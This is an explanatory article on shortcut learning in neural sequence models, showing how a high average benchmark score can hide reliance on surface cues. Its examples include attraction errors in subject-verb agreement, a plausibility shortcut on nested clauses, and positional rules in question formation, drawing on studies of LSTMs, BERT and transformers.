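# Shortcut learning in neural sequence models: how a high average score can hide reliance on surface patterns

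## Shortcuts, and how an average score hides them

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine learning system reaches the right answers by a rule other than the one its designers meant it to learn. It is usually compared to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to add, read and keep track of the calendar, tapping out its answers with a hoof. A commission of thirteen people looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer, which earlier tests had not done carefully. He reported in *Clever Hans* (1907) that Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. For sums, the results were 29 right out of 31 and 3 out of 31. When large blinders hid the questioner, Hans gave 2 right answers in 35 trials, compared with 89% when the questioner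 was in view. Hans was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made without noticing when the taps reached the right number.

The questioner at a public exhibition nearly always knows the answer, so Hans would have scored above 90% in his public performances. That score would have been accurate but useless as a measure of arithmetic, because in almost none of the trials would watching the questioner and doing the sum have led to different numbers of taps.

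The standard definition of shortcuts in machine learning comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). It defines them as decision rules, or ways of getting from an input to an answer, that do well on standard benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with known answers) but fail under more demanding conditions. The paper gives the example of a small neural network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy falls to chance on pictures that break the layout, because it learned position instead of shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons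 are smaller), and no test with the same layout can distinguish them.

The same thing happens outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's rate of pneumonia to make its predictions.

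The position rule is a shortcut only because people wanted a classifier of shapes. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging. A claim of shortcut learning therefore has to name both the rule the task requires and the rule the model appears to use.

### Sequence models and the usual test

A sequence model is a neural network that processes an ordered series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An LSTM, the leading design of the mid-2010s, processes one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, relates each token to the others in the passage. Both are long calculations with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training runs the calculation on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that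 reduces the error. It repeats this for many examples.

The network gets examples and answers but not the rule, and every rule that fits the examples reduces the error. Which of those rules the network acquires depends partly on its inductive bias, the tendency to learn one rule rather than another when both fit the training data.

Researchers usually test a network by splitting one large set of items at random, training on the larger part and testing on the rest. This catches rote learning, because a network that had only memorized the training answers would fail on new items. Both parts come from the same source, so the held-out part is an in-distribution test set, meaning it has the same mix of topics, phrasings and writing habits as the training data.

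Randomly splitting a dataset into training and held-out items can hide a shortcut, as Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, explains using the word "not". In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers paid online workers to write the second sentences. Many workers wrote contradictions by inserting "not", for example by turning "the man is sleeping" into "the man is not sleeping", so "not" came to predict the answer "contradiction". This rule fails when the first sentence is "the man is awake", which entails "the man is not sleeping". But a random split leaves the pattern about equally common in the training and held-out items, so a model that relies on it does well on both.

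Large language models mostly answer benchmark questions from an instruction, without training on that benchmark's own examples, so "in-distribution" describes them only loosely. But the benchmark items still contain surface patterns, and a model can score higher by using these patterns regardless of where it learned them.

### The arithmetic of the average

To see how much a shortcut can hide, we can divide the test items into agreeing items, where the shortcut and the intended rule give the same answer, and conflicting items, where the shortcut gives the wrong one. Machine-learning papers often call these "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting", as *Learning from Failure* (2020) does. Someone must first define the shortcut precisely enough to sort items by it. *UNMASK* (2026) does this by having a language model propose surface patterns in a dataset, each with a short piece of code that returns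 true or false for any input. This gives a fair working definition of a surface pattern as a feature that one can read off an item without solving it.

Let p be the share of conflicting items. Aggregate accuracy, the share of all items that a model answers correctly, is then a weighted average:

accuracy = (1 − p) × accuracy on agreeing items + p × accuracy on conflicting items

If a model goes from getting every conflicting item right to getting every one wrong, only the last term changes, falling from p to zero. Failing these items therefore lowers the average score by at most p. If one item in twenty is conflicting, a shortcut can lower the score by at most five percentage points.

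The average score alone can't determine the two accuracies in the formula, because it gives one equation for two unknowns. With p at 5%, a model scores 95% if it gets every agreeing item right and every conflicting item wrong, or if it gets every conflicting item right and 94.7% of the agreeing ones. Accuracy on the conflicting items could also be anywhere in between, so a score of 95% puts no limit on how well or badly the model does where the shortcut fails.

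An invented example shows how this affects a comparison between two models. A test has 1,000 items, 50 of them conflicting. Model A uses only the shortcut. Model B does the task and gets 94% right on both kinds of item.

| Items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 950 agreeing | 950 right (100%) | 893 right (94%) |
| 50 conflicting | 0 right (0%) | 47 right (94%) |
| All 1,000 | 95% | 94% |
| A new test, half agreeing and half conflicting | 50% | 94% |

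A scores higher than B on the ordinary test, but on the half-and-half test A drops to 50% while B stays at 94%. Only the mix of items differs between the last two rows, so whoever assembled the test determined which model scored higher, probably without knowing it. A's score is always one minus the share of conflicting items and B's is always 94%, so B scores higher once that share passes 6%.

Researchers use half-and-half tests like this. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) measures accuracy on a test set sampled so that the misleading feature and the right answer no longer go together, then subtracts that from the official score. Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *Learning Shortcuts*, recount that BERT, a transformer Google released in 2018, came within three points of the human baseline on a language-understanding benchmark. It scored no better than chance after researchers removed cues such as the word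 "not".

Other real cases are less clear-cut than Model A. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) grouped items by correct answer and misleading feature, then compared average accuracy with accuracy on the worst group. In one of their datasets, photographs of birds are pasted onto backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appear over water; only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A standard image network scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. On a task of telling blond hair from dark, with few blond men in the data, it scored 94.8% and 41.1%. BERT scored 82.5% and 65.7% on the inference dataset MultiNLI, where the misleading feature was negation words. The smallest MultiNLI group, entailed sentences that contain a negation word, made up 1,521 of 206,175 training items. In a test with the same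 mix, getting all of that group wrong would lower the average by about 0.7 points.

A network that relied only on the shortcut would have scored zero on the conflicting groups, and none of these networks behaved that way. They seem to use the shortcut for some answers and a better method for others. Because this mixture is usual, the size of the gap is more informative than labeling a network "shortcut" or "no shortcut".

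Scoring the conflicting items separately gives an imprecise estimate because there are so few of them. The standard 95% interval for a proportion θ measured on N items is θ ± 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/N). With 25 right out of 50, the margin is about 14 points either way, so a measured 50% could reflect a true accuracy of 40% or 60%. Reducing the margin to three points takes nearly 1,070 conflicting items. If one item in twenty conflicts, a random test would need more than 21,000 items to contain that many.

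The textbook formula also fails for scores near 0% or 100%, where a model that relies on a shortcut may well score. For Model A's 0 out of 50, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show by simulation that the formula's intervals are too narrow on small tests, and recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval puts Model A between 0% and 7% on the conflicting items and Model B between 84% and 98%. Fifty items are plenty to tell these two models apart, but too few to distinguish a score of 45% from one of 55%.

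### Other reasons for a misleading score

A gap in accuracy between agreeing and conflicting items suggests a shortcut, but other explanations need to be ruled out. Random error is the easiest to rule out because it affects both kinds of item equally. Model B makes mistakes at the same rate on both, so its accuracy does not depend on whether the shortcut works, and its errors visibly lower the average score.

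Memorised test items are hard to distinguish from shortcuts because both produce a high score without the ability the test was meant to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines data contamination as the presence of benchmark examples, or close variants of them, in a model's training text. A memorised answer helps only on items the model has seen, whereas a shortcut also works on new items that contain the pattern, but not on items without it.

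Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested these predictions in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*. Models were already known to keep much of their accuracy on MultiNLI after all the nouns are deleted, which ought to make many items unanswerable. To find out why, the researchers built 368 new inference items from sentences published after 1 September 2026, too late for any of their eight large language models to have seen them. Some items imitated the style of MultiNLI, including its giveaway words, while others avoided the best-known giveaways. With the nouns deleted, all eight models kept more of their above-chance performance on the imitation items (50–75%) than on the others (37–57%). The researchers then kept only nouns and verbs, which removed "not" and similar words. All seven models tested on this version now kept less of their above-chance performance on the imitation items (42–59%) than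 on the others (62–74%).

This reversal is what we would expect if the models relied on a shortcut, but not if they had memorised the examples. However, most items had only one human checker, and the sentences without the cue were also longer. The result also does not rule out that the commercial models, whose training data are secret, memorised MultiNLI itself. Still, the reversal is hard to explain by anything except the words that carry the cue.

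The same models scored between 93% and 98% on intact items without cues, so they could draw the inference without them. But on items with deletions, the models relied on any cues that were present. Evidence that a model uses a shortcut therefore doesn't show that it lacks the ability to draw the inference.

The explanations can also be true together. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes that benchmark scores reflect a mix of memorised text, sound generalisation within familiar material and reliance on surface patterns. It also reports that sensitivity to changes in wording rises with contamination, whereas Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no link between exposure and robustness. The two results don't flatly contradict each other, because changing an item's wording and deleting a whole class of words are different tests. But they are a reason not to assume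 that one cause accounts for every inflated score.

Conflicting items may also be harder than agreeing ones, for example because they are longer or contain rarer constructions, and a model may do worse on them for that reason alone. On questions with two options, a model that cannot solve the items should score near 50%. A score well below that means something is steering it to the wrong option, as a shortcut would. Scores between chance and the model's usual level are ambiguous, and to interpret them the experimenter needs control items of the same difficulty on which the shortcut gives the right answer.

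*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) adds a further check, in which the model is trained a little more on a small number of the kind of items it handles poorly and then tested again. If the gap in scores closes, the original training data probably lacked variety, and if it stays open, the model has a deeper weakness. This helps locate the fault, but even a model that recovers quickly was using the wrong rule before the extra training.

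### Ways of looking past the average

Four devices recur in this research, each of them a way to obtain or approximate a score on conflicting items.

- A difficult subset consists of the conflicting or structurally complex items of an existing test, scored separately; *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), for example, counts as "hard" the items that a classifier gets wrong when it sees only the second sentence.
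- A challenge set is a test built so that a named shortcut fails on a known part of it, which gets round the shortage of conflicting items in ordinary data.
- A distractor is material added to an item that should not change the answer, such as an irrelevant sentence in a passage that the model has to answer questions about.
- A partial-input baseline is a model that receives only part of each item, to see how much it can answer without the rest: a simple word-counting classifier that never saw the first sentence got 54.3% on MultiNLI in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiments, where guessing gives about a third.

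## Subject-verb agreement and the nearest noun

In English, a present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". Choosing "are" requires identifying "keys" as the subject, although "cabinet" is closer to the verb. A simpler rule is to agree with the nearest noun before the verb. It works for most sentences, because the subject is usually the last noun before its verb. It fails when the noun just before the verb is not the subject and differs from it in number. Linguists call an intervening noun of the opposite number an attractor, because it tends to draw the verb into agreeing with it. In the sentence above, "cabinet" is an attractor, and the simpler rule wrongly gives "is". In "The keys to the cabinets are on the table", both rules give "are" because both nouns are plural.

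### The 2016 experiment

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences and cut each one off just before a present-tense verb. They trained an LSTM with only 50 units to predict whether the missing verb was singular or plural. The network received each word as an arbitrary code without its spelling, so it could not look for a final "-s" and had to learn from the examples which nouns are plural. The researchers used 9% of the items for training, 1% for tuning and 90% for testing, which gave them enough rare constructions to score separately.

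They also trained baselines that received only the nouns of each sentence, in their original order. Without the verbs and words such as "to" and "that", these baselines had little information about which noun was the subject. The baseline with common nouns alone was wrong on 4.2% of the test items, and one that also received pronouns and names was wrong on 4.5%, compared with 0.83% for the full network. Networks with almost no access to grammar therefore had an average score less than four percentage points below that of the full network.

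The error rates spread out once the researchers sorted the items by the last noun between subject and verb:

| Test items | Full network | Common nouns only |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.83% | 4.2% |
| Last intervening noun matches a singular subject | 0.7% | – |
| Last intervening noun matches a plural subject | 1.4% | – |
| Last intervening noun is an attractor, singular subject | 6.5% | 46.4% (both kinds of subject) |
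| Last intervening noun is an attractor, plural subject | 5.4% | |

These figures limit how common the conflicting items can be. If p is the share of items whose last intervening noun is an attractor, then 0.464 × p is at most 0.042, because the common-noun baseline's errors on those items cannot outnumber its total errors. So p is at most about 9%. A program that always agreed with the nearest noun would therefore get roughly nine in ten items right, or more, while failing every item in the attractor rows.

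The LSTM was clearly not such a program, since it got about 94% of those items right, but the attractors did affect it. The items with a matching noun are a good control because they also have an extra noun between subject and verb, and the error rate barely rose on them. Distance alone also did little harm, since accuracy held up across gaps of up to 15 words when there was no noun in between. The conflict in number raised the error rate, and more attractors raised it further. With four in a row, the network was wrong 17.6% of the time, and the noun-only baselines were wrong up to 84% of the time.

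The network made more errors when the sentence contained a relative clause. In "The landmarks this article lists here are…", the attractor "article" is the subject of "lists", and the writer has left out the optional "that" which would mark the start of the clause. Among items with a single attractor, the error rate was 3.2% without a relative clause, 9.9% with one that began with a word like "that", and 25% when that word was missing. Always answering "singular" would have been wrong about 32% of the time, so the network did only slightly better than that on the last group. It seems to have relied heavily on small function words to find the structure of the sentence.

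The network's internal activity fits this mixture. One of the 50 units consistently stored the number of the main subject, and another tracked the number of the most recent noun. A third switched from the main subject's number to the new subject's when the network reached "that", but lost this information as the clause grew longer.

Linzen and colleagues retrained the network only on harder sentences, those with at least one noun between subject and verb. Errors on items with exactly one attractor fell from 4.1% to 3.0%, even though the new training set was less than half the size. Accuracy improved only mildly on items with more attractors, and the same change slightly worsened the performance of a related network that judged whether whole sentences were grammatical. The researchers called the improvement quantitative rather than qualitative, which seems right.

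The very high average is also partly due to English. Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018), in *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, gave a similar task to a larger LSTM in Basque, where the verb agrees with its subject, object and indirect object, and word order is fairly free. Accuracy was 87.1% for the subjects of transitive verbs and 93.8% for the category that covers objects and the subjects of intransitive verbs. The weakness was visible in these scores without sorting the items. Part of it came from the task, because Basque speakers often omit the subject and the network then had to guess its number.

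### Can a network learn agreement from predicting words?

The 2016 network was given the correct verb number for every training sentence, whereas language models learn to predict each next word from plain text without such labels. Agreement is only one of many things that help them do this. Researchers can test such a model by giving it "The keys to the cabinet" and checking whether it assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is".

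When Linzen and colleagues trained their LSTM this way, its error rate was 6.78%, higher than that of the noun-only baselines, which had the advantage of direct training on verb number. On the hardest items the LSTM did worse than chance, so the attractors were leading it to the wrong verb. Since 50 units may be too few to predict words from a vocabulary of 10,000, the researchers also tested a Google language model with over a billion parameters, one of the strongest of its day. It was wrong on 28.5% of items with one attractor, compared with 32.6% for their own small model on the same sentences. They concluded that next-word prediction is not enough to learn agreement, and that networks need more direct training on it.

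Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues overturned this conclusion about two years later in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018). They trained LSTMs only to predict the next word, using 90 million words of Wikipedia, but searched carefully for good settings. On the 2016 test items, their model did far better than Google's and came close to the directly trained network. They couldn't say which of the differences from Google's model mattered most.

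They also tested whether the model could choose the right verb without help from meaning. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model could pick the plural because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. So they replaced the content words of real sentences with random words of the same grammatical form, producing nonsense such as "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". Accuracy in English fell from 81.0% to 74.1%, though from only 41 original sentences. In Italian, the model's accuracy fell about as much as people's did on the same items, from 92.1% to 85.5% for the model and from 94.5% to 88.4% for Italian speakers.

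A network built in much the same way looked far worse in Marvin and Linzen's *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018). They used templates to generate about 350,000 pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, which let them test constructions too rare to find in a corpus. They counted the model as right when it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Goldberg's *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (2019) then ran most of the same sentences through BERT, hiding the verb and comparing BERT's scores for the verb's two forms.

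| Agreement | LSTM | BERT (base version) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The author laughs" | 94% | 100% | 96% |
| "The bankers knew the officer smiles" | 99% | 83% | 93% |
| "The farmer near the parents smiles" | 57% | 85% | 85% |
| "The farmer that the parents love swims" | 50% | 89% | 85% |

The LSTM's 50% in the last row equals chance, but it is an average over four combinations of singular and plural nouns, and accuracy varied widely among them. When both nouns were singular, the model was right 83% of the time. When the subject was plural and the noun in the clause was singular, as in "The authors that the minister likes laugh", it was right 18% of the time. With two plural nouns it was right 50% of the time, so agreement with the nearest noun cannot fully explain the errors. The model was also generally biased towards singular verbs.

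BERT removed most of this weakness, and on the 2016 Wikipedia items it scored 96–97% whether there was one attractor or four. The comparison somewhat favors BERT, because it uses words both before and after the verb, it was trained on more text, and Goldberg had to discard some items, including every Wikipedia sentence with "is" or "are". The nearest noun is also not the only possible trap. In the "bankers" row, the nearest noun is the right one and the first noun is the distraction, so the LSTM could have scored 99% by using the shortcut, but BERT's 83% could not come from using it consistently. Linzen and Baroni (2020), in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, report that LSTMs also sometimes give too much weight to the first noun of a sentence.

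Together, the later studies refute the claim that next-word prediction cannot teach agreement. They support the 2016 study's other main point, that average scores are poor evidence of whether a model has learned agreement. Marvin and Linzen cite an early attention-only model that predicted text slightly better on average than an LSTM but made three times as many errors on difficult cases of agreement.

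### People make attraction errors too

A speaker who makes an attraction error may still know the rule. Psychologists have long asked people to finish sentences that begin with phrases such as "The key to the cabinets", and some people continue with "are". In an experiment described in *Keeping it simple*, speakers made agreement errors 9.2% of the time when the two nouns differed in number and 1.8% when they matched. The 2016 network's error rates, about 6% and 1%, are of the same order, although choosing a verb form for a Wikipedia sentence is a different task from speaking aloud.

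If adults who know the grammar make these errors, a network that makes them might also have learned the right rule but apply it unreliably. One way to test this is to check whether people and networks make errors in the same kinds of sentence. People make more errors when the attractor is in a prepositional phrase ("to the cabinets") than when it is in a relative clause, whereas the 2016 network had more trouble with relative clauses. Arehalli and Linzen (2024), in *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*, compared LSTM language models with six sets of human findings. The models reproduced some, such as the finding that plural attractors cause more errors than singular ones, but missed others, such as the effect of an attractor's distance in the sentence structure. The transformer GPT-2 made fewer errors than the LSTMs, but its pattern of errors was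 no closer to that of people.

Reading times show a similar effect. People slow down at a wrong verb, but less so in "The key to the cabinets were rusty", where a plural noun seems to agree with it. von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, tested eleven transformers of up to 4 billion parameters for the same effect, using surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability. When the subject was singular and the attractor was in a prepositional phrase, a plural attractor lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb by 2.4 bits, making that verb about five times as probable. The right verb was still about thirty times as probable as the wrong one, a gap of nearly 5 bits, so a score that only counts right and wrong choices would often miss the attractor's influence. With object relative clauses, the models differed from one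 another, and none reproduced the human pattern.

### Agreement in more recent models

The nearest-noun rule can also be a stage in training. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tested copies of small transformers, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, saved at many points during training. At first the models nearly always gave "is" a higher probability than "are", because "is" is more common. Then they began to match the verb to the noun just before it. Accuracy rose sharply for plural subjects with no attractor and fell sharply for singular subjects with a plural attractor. It improved on every kind of sentence only later. The average showed little of these changes because gains on some items cancelled losses on others. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that transformers learn the frequencies of single words first, then of pairs, then of longer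 sequences. They present the work as exploratory, and it covers only English sentences with prepositional phrases.

*Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) shows that accuracy on subject-verb agreement can depend heavily on the training text. Its models scored at or near 100% on sentences whose nouns all matched in number, regardless of the value of one parameter of the training data. On sentences with mismatched nouns, accuracy rose with that parameter from poor to nearly 100%.

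The usual measure for fully trained models is BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of sentence pairs like those of Marvin and Linzen. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformers and found median accuracies above 85% for every agreement category in BLiMP. It also cautions that BLiMP's categories combine cases of unequal difficulty, so a high score for a category could still hide errors on the items with attractors. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilt the benchmark with common, rare and very rare words and tested open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters. In seven of these models, overall accuracy was 0.6 to 2.6 points lower with very rare words than with common ones. On pairs that differed in agreement endings, accuracy held steady or sometimes rose, so the models' success on agreement does not depend much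 on familiar vocabulary.

### Nested clauses and plausible meanings

Researchers can also ask large language models directly who did what in a sentence, but this allows a different shortcut, choosing the answer that makes sense. Questions about "The cat that the dog chased meowed" are easy to answer even without using its grammar, since dogs chase cats and cats meow.

Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, built CenterBench to separate this shortcut from parsing. It has 360 sentences with one to six nested clauses, such as "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over". Half describe plausible events, and the rest pair each noun with verbs that suit a different noun, so that a doctor patrols and a lawyer diagnoses. The six questions about each noun, 9,720 in all, range from "What did the dog do?" to the chain of events behind an action.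 A system that relied on structure alone should do equally well on both halves.

The researchers tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded. When the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, their accuracy fell from about 80% with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six. Plausibility made little difference at one or two levels of nesting. It began to help at the third level, and by the sixth the average gap was just over 9 points.

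The paper's headline figures are larger, with median gaps of 26.8 points for Claude, 22.6 for Gemini and 14.6 for DeepSeek, each taken over 36 combinations of nesting level and question type. These medians are a poor guide to the typical loss. The accuracies that the paper tabulates for Claude imply a mean gap of about 8 points, nearly all of it from the easiest questions. On those questions, at six levels of nesting, Claude answered 80.9% correctly for plausible sentences and 43.0% for implausible ones. On questions about the consequences of a noun's involvement, the three models did worse on plausible sentences, averaging 14.8% compared with 20.4% on implausible ones.

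Reasoning before answering helped a great deal, but unevenly. Claude's scores on the easy six-level questions rose to 94.6% and 91.9%, which nearly closed the gap. On the medium six-level questions, the gap grew from almost zero to 13 points. Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on the plausible sentences. In one case, Gemini answered that nobody in the sentence read rights to the mailman, although grammatically the teacher did.

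It is harder to tell how much of this gap reflects a shortcut than in the agreement tests, where only a noun's number changes. The two halves of CenterBench use different nouns and verbs, and the implausible sentences contain awkward phrases such as "pedaled past" and "trumpeted at", which could make them harder for other reasons. Madhusudan and colleagues reply that plausibility cannot be separated from familiar word combinations, and that using the same nouns throughout would leave too few suitable verbs. Their explanation is fair, but the confound remains. The fact that the gap widens with depth is better evidence of a shortcut than its size, since odd wording alone should also have lowered performance at the first two levels.

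They also compared the models with people, who showed no consistent advantage on plausible sentences. Human accuracy on those sentences was 83% at one level, 67% at two, 39% at three and 72% at four. But only 24 people took part, each reading a single sentence, so each percentage comes from 18 answers about one sentence. The margin of error on the 72% is about 21 points either way. The dip and recovery could easily be due to chance or to the particular sentences chosen, and showing that people handle these sentences differently from models would take a much larger study.

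## Question formation: two rules that fit the same training data

In the agreement experiments, the training data and the ordinary test both included some attractors. Researchers can also leave conflicting items out of both, as with the pictures of stars and moons. Even a perfect score on the ordinary test then doesn't show which rule the network follows, so researchers test it afterwards on a separate set of conflicting items.

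The usual task is to turn an English statement into a yes-or-no question. One way is to move the first auxiliary verb, such as "does" or "don't", to the front of the sentence. This positional rule is the shortcut. The correct, structural rule is to move the auxiliary of the main clause. The results differ when a relative clause puts another auxiliary before the main one:

| Statement | Positional rule | Structural rule |
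|---|---|---|
| My walrus does move. | Does my walrus move? | Does my walrus move? |
| The newts who don't fly do see my yak. | Don't the newts who fly do see my yak? | Do the newts who don't fly see my yak? |

The example comes from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences like the second one turned into questions but all learn the structural rule, so they must be born with a preference for rules based on structure. Other linguists dispute how rare this evidence is. With neural networks, experimenters can make sure the training data contains none of it.

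### Which networks choose the structural rule?

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, generated sentences from a 75-word vocabulary. Each ended with a marker that meant either "copy this statement" or "turn it into a question". Only statements to be copied could have a relative clause after the subject, so both rules fitted every question in the training data and the ordinary test. A separate test set contained only questions on which the two rules give different answers. The researchers scored only the first word of each output on this set, because most networks made unrelated mistakes later in the sentence. That word was nearly always one of the sentence's two auxiliaries, so a low score means that the network was using the positional rule.

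The second task was to put a past-tense sentence into the present. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "My zebra by the yaks swims", but a network that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun writes "swim". Again, agreeing with the subject and agreeing with the nearest noun gave the same answer on every training example.

The researchers compared simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, which are relatives of LSTMs. All three read one word at a time. Some versions had attention, which lets a network look back at the input while producing its output. "Content" attention depends on the words it looks back at, while "location" attention does not. The ON-LSTM is an LSTM variant designed to favour nested structure. The tree network combines words in the order given by the sentence's correct parse, which divides the sentence into nested phrases. Each score is the median over 100 copies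 of a network that differed only in their random seed, which determines the network's initial settings and the order of its training examples.

| Network | Questions: ordinary test | Questions: conflicting | Tense: ordinary test | Tense: conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent, content attention | 100% | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GRU, content attention | 100% | 17% | 100% | 0% |
| LSTM, content attention | 100% | 1% | 100% | 0% |
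| GRU, location attention | 77% | 78% | 81% | 0% |
| ON-LSTM | 93% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Tree network | 96% | 99% | 96% | 94% |

The first three networks all had perfect scores on the ordinary test, but their scores on questions where the two rules conflict ranged from 1% to 64%. Two of the networks without trees mostly used the structural rule for questions, but neither did so for tense. McCoy and colleagues concluded that something specific to the question task had favoured the right answer, and that only the tree network was generally biased towards structure.

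The network needed the right tree to score well on conflicting items. With trees that ignored the real phrases, its scores on these items fell to 5% for questions and 7% for tense. A GRU without a tree scored 35% and 0% when the researchers added brackets around the phrases. Yet both kinds of network could learn either rule almost perfectly from training data that unambiguously supported it, so they differed in inductive bias rather than ability.

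*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported that transformers did best on the ordinary tests but had a strong bias toward the positional rules. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) gave a small transformer a stack, a memory that returns the newest item first, which suits tracking unfinished phrases. On questions where the two rules conflict, the best version gave the complete structural answer an average probability of 32% and the complete positional answer 2%. An ordinary transformer gave them 0.5% and 11%. So a network can develop a bias toward the structural rule for questions without being given parse trees. However, these are averages of five runs that varied widely, and every transformer in the study still favored the nearest noun on a version of the tense task.

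### Training for longer

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found that ordinary transformers could also learn the structural rules if trained long enough. They used McCoy and colleagues' data and trained for 300,000 steps, far beyond the point where accuracy on agreeing items stopped improving. After that point, average accuracy rose from under 40% to nearly 90% on conflicting questions, and from under 50% to nearly 80% on the tense task. Transformers of intermediate depth did best, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely succeeded.

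Earlier studies followed normal practice and stopped training when the score on held-out items levelled off. But both rules gave the same answers on all of those items, so the score could not show that the network's rule was still changing. The misleading average hid the shortcut and also led researchers to end training before the network could stop relying on it.

Long training may not be enough by itself. According to later work by Qin and colleagues, *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) found that transformers learned the structural rule only when they were trained to predict each next word.

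### How the other sentences steer the choice

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, showed that which rule a network learns also depends on the statements it learns to copy. They kept the ambiguous questions the same and changed only these statements. In nested statements, a relative clause interrupts the main clause ("The newts who don't fly do see my yak"). In right-branching ones, it comes at the end ("The newts do see my yak who does fly"). When the copied statements were all right-branching, or when there were none, all 50 runs failed to learn the structural rule. When they were all nested, the runs strongly favoured it. Every run scored 100% on the ordinary test.

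Their explanation is that nearby words are enough to predict the verbs in a right-branching sentence, whereas a nested sentence requires the network to track which subject belongs to which verb. So the data were ambiguous only about questions. The copied statements still contained evidence that English depends on structure, and the network could apply it to questions. McCoy and colleagues found something similar. One of their GRUs scored 4% on conflicting tense items when trained on the tense task alone, and 99% when it was also trained to form questions and the sentences in both tasks had auxiliaries. They suspected that it had simply learned agreement from the copied statements in the question data.

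Mixing the two kinds of statement made the outcome less predictable. Replacing just 1% of the nested statements with right-branching ones made models noticeably less likely to learn the structural rule. In some runs, accuracy on questions where the two rules conflict swung up and down throughout training, while accuracy on questions where they agree stayed perfect. The runs that settled ended at either 0% or 100% on the conflicting questions, and runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at opposite extremes. Qin and colleagues attribute the swings to competition between the two rules, each supported by part of the data.

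The variety of the statements mattered as well. The researchers measured it by counting the different sentence structures among the nested statements, ignoring the choice of words:

- With fewer than 5 structures, the networks memorised. They applied the structural rule to structures like those they had copied, but guessed on the rest.
- With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and the result depended heavily on the seed.
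- With 50 or more, the networks reliably settled on the structural rule.

The same stages appeared when 99% of the statements were right-branching and only the remaining 1% became more varied, but the networks ended up following the positional rule. More variety therefore made a network more likely to learn a general rule, but not necessarily the right one.

These results come from artificial sentences and small networks. Qin and colleagues caution that the results may not hold for larger models or for models that learn many tasks at once.

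### Why an average over runs can mislead

Researchers often deal with variation between seeds by training several copies of a model and reporting the mean score. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 80 copies of each question-forming transformer and looked at all the scores. In one comparison, where 90% of the copied statements were nested, transformers with three layers mostly scored around 70% on conflicting questions. Those with six layers split into two groups, most at 100% and some at 0%.

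Suppose that 70% of the six-layer runs had scored 100% and the rest 0%. Their mean would also be 70%, so the two designs would look equally good. But a typical three-layer network gets three in ten conflicting questions wrong, while a six-layer network would get either all of them right or all of them wrong. Like aggregate accuracy, the mean over runs is a weighted average, and it can be a score that hardly any network gets. The median would also hide the failures, because it would be 100%.

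A few runs may not reveal the split either. In the same invented case, three runs would all succeed about 34% of the time (0.7³) and all fail about 3% of the time (0.3³), so a researcher who trained three copies would see no disagreement about 37% of the time.

The mean can also make a gradual change look sudden. When Zhao and colleagues raised the share of nested statements to 10%, mean accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80%, though some runs were still at 0% and others were between 80% and 100%. The extra nested statements made runs more likely to learn the structural rule, but some runs still didn't learn it even when every copied statement was nested.

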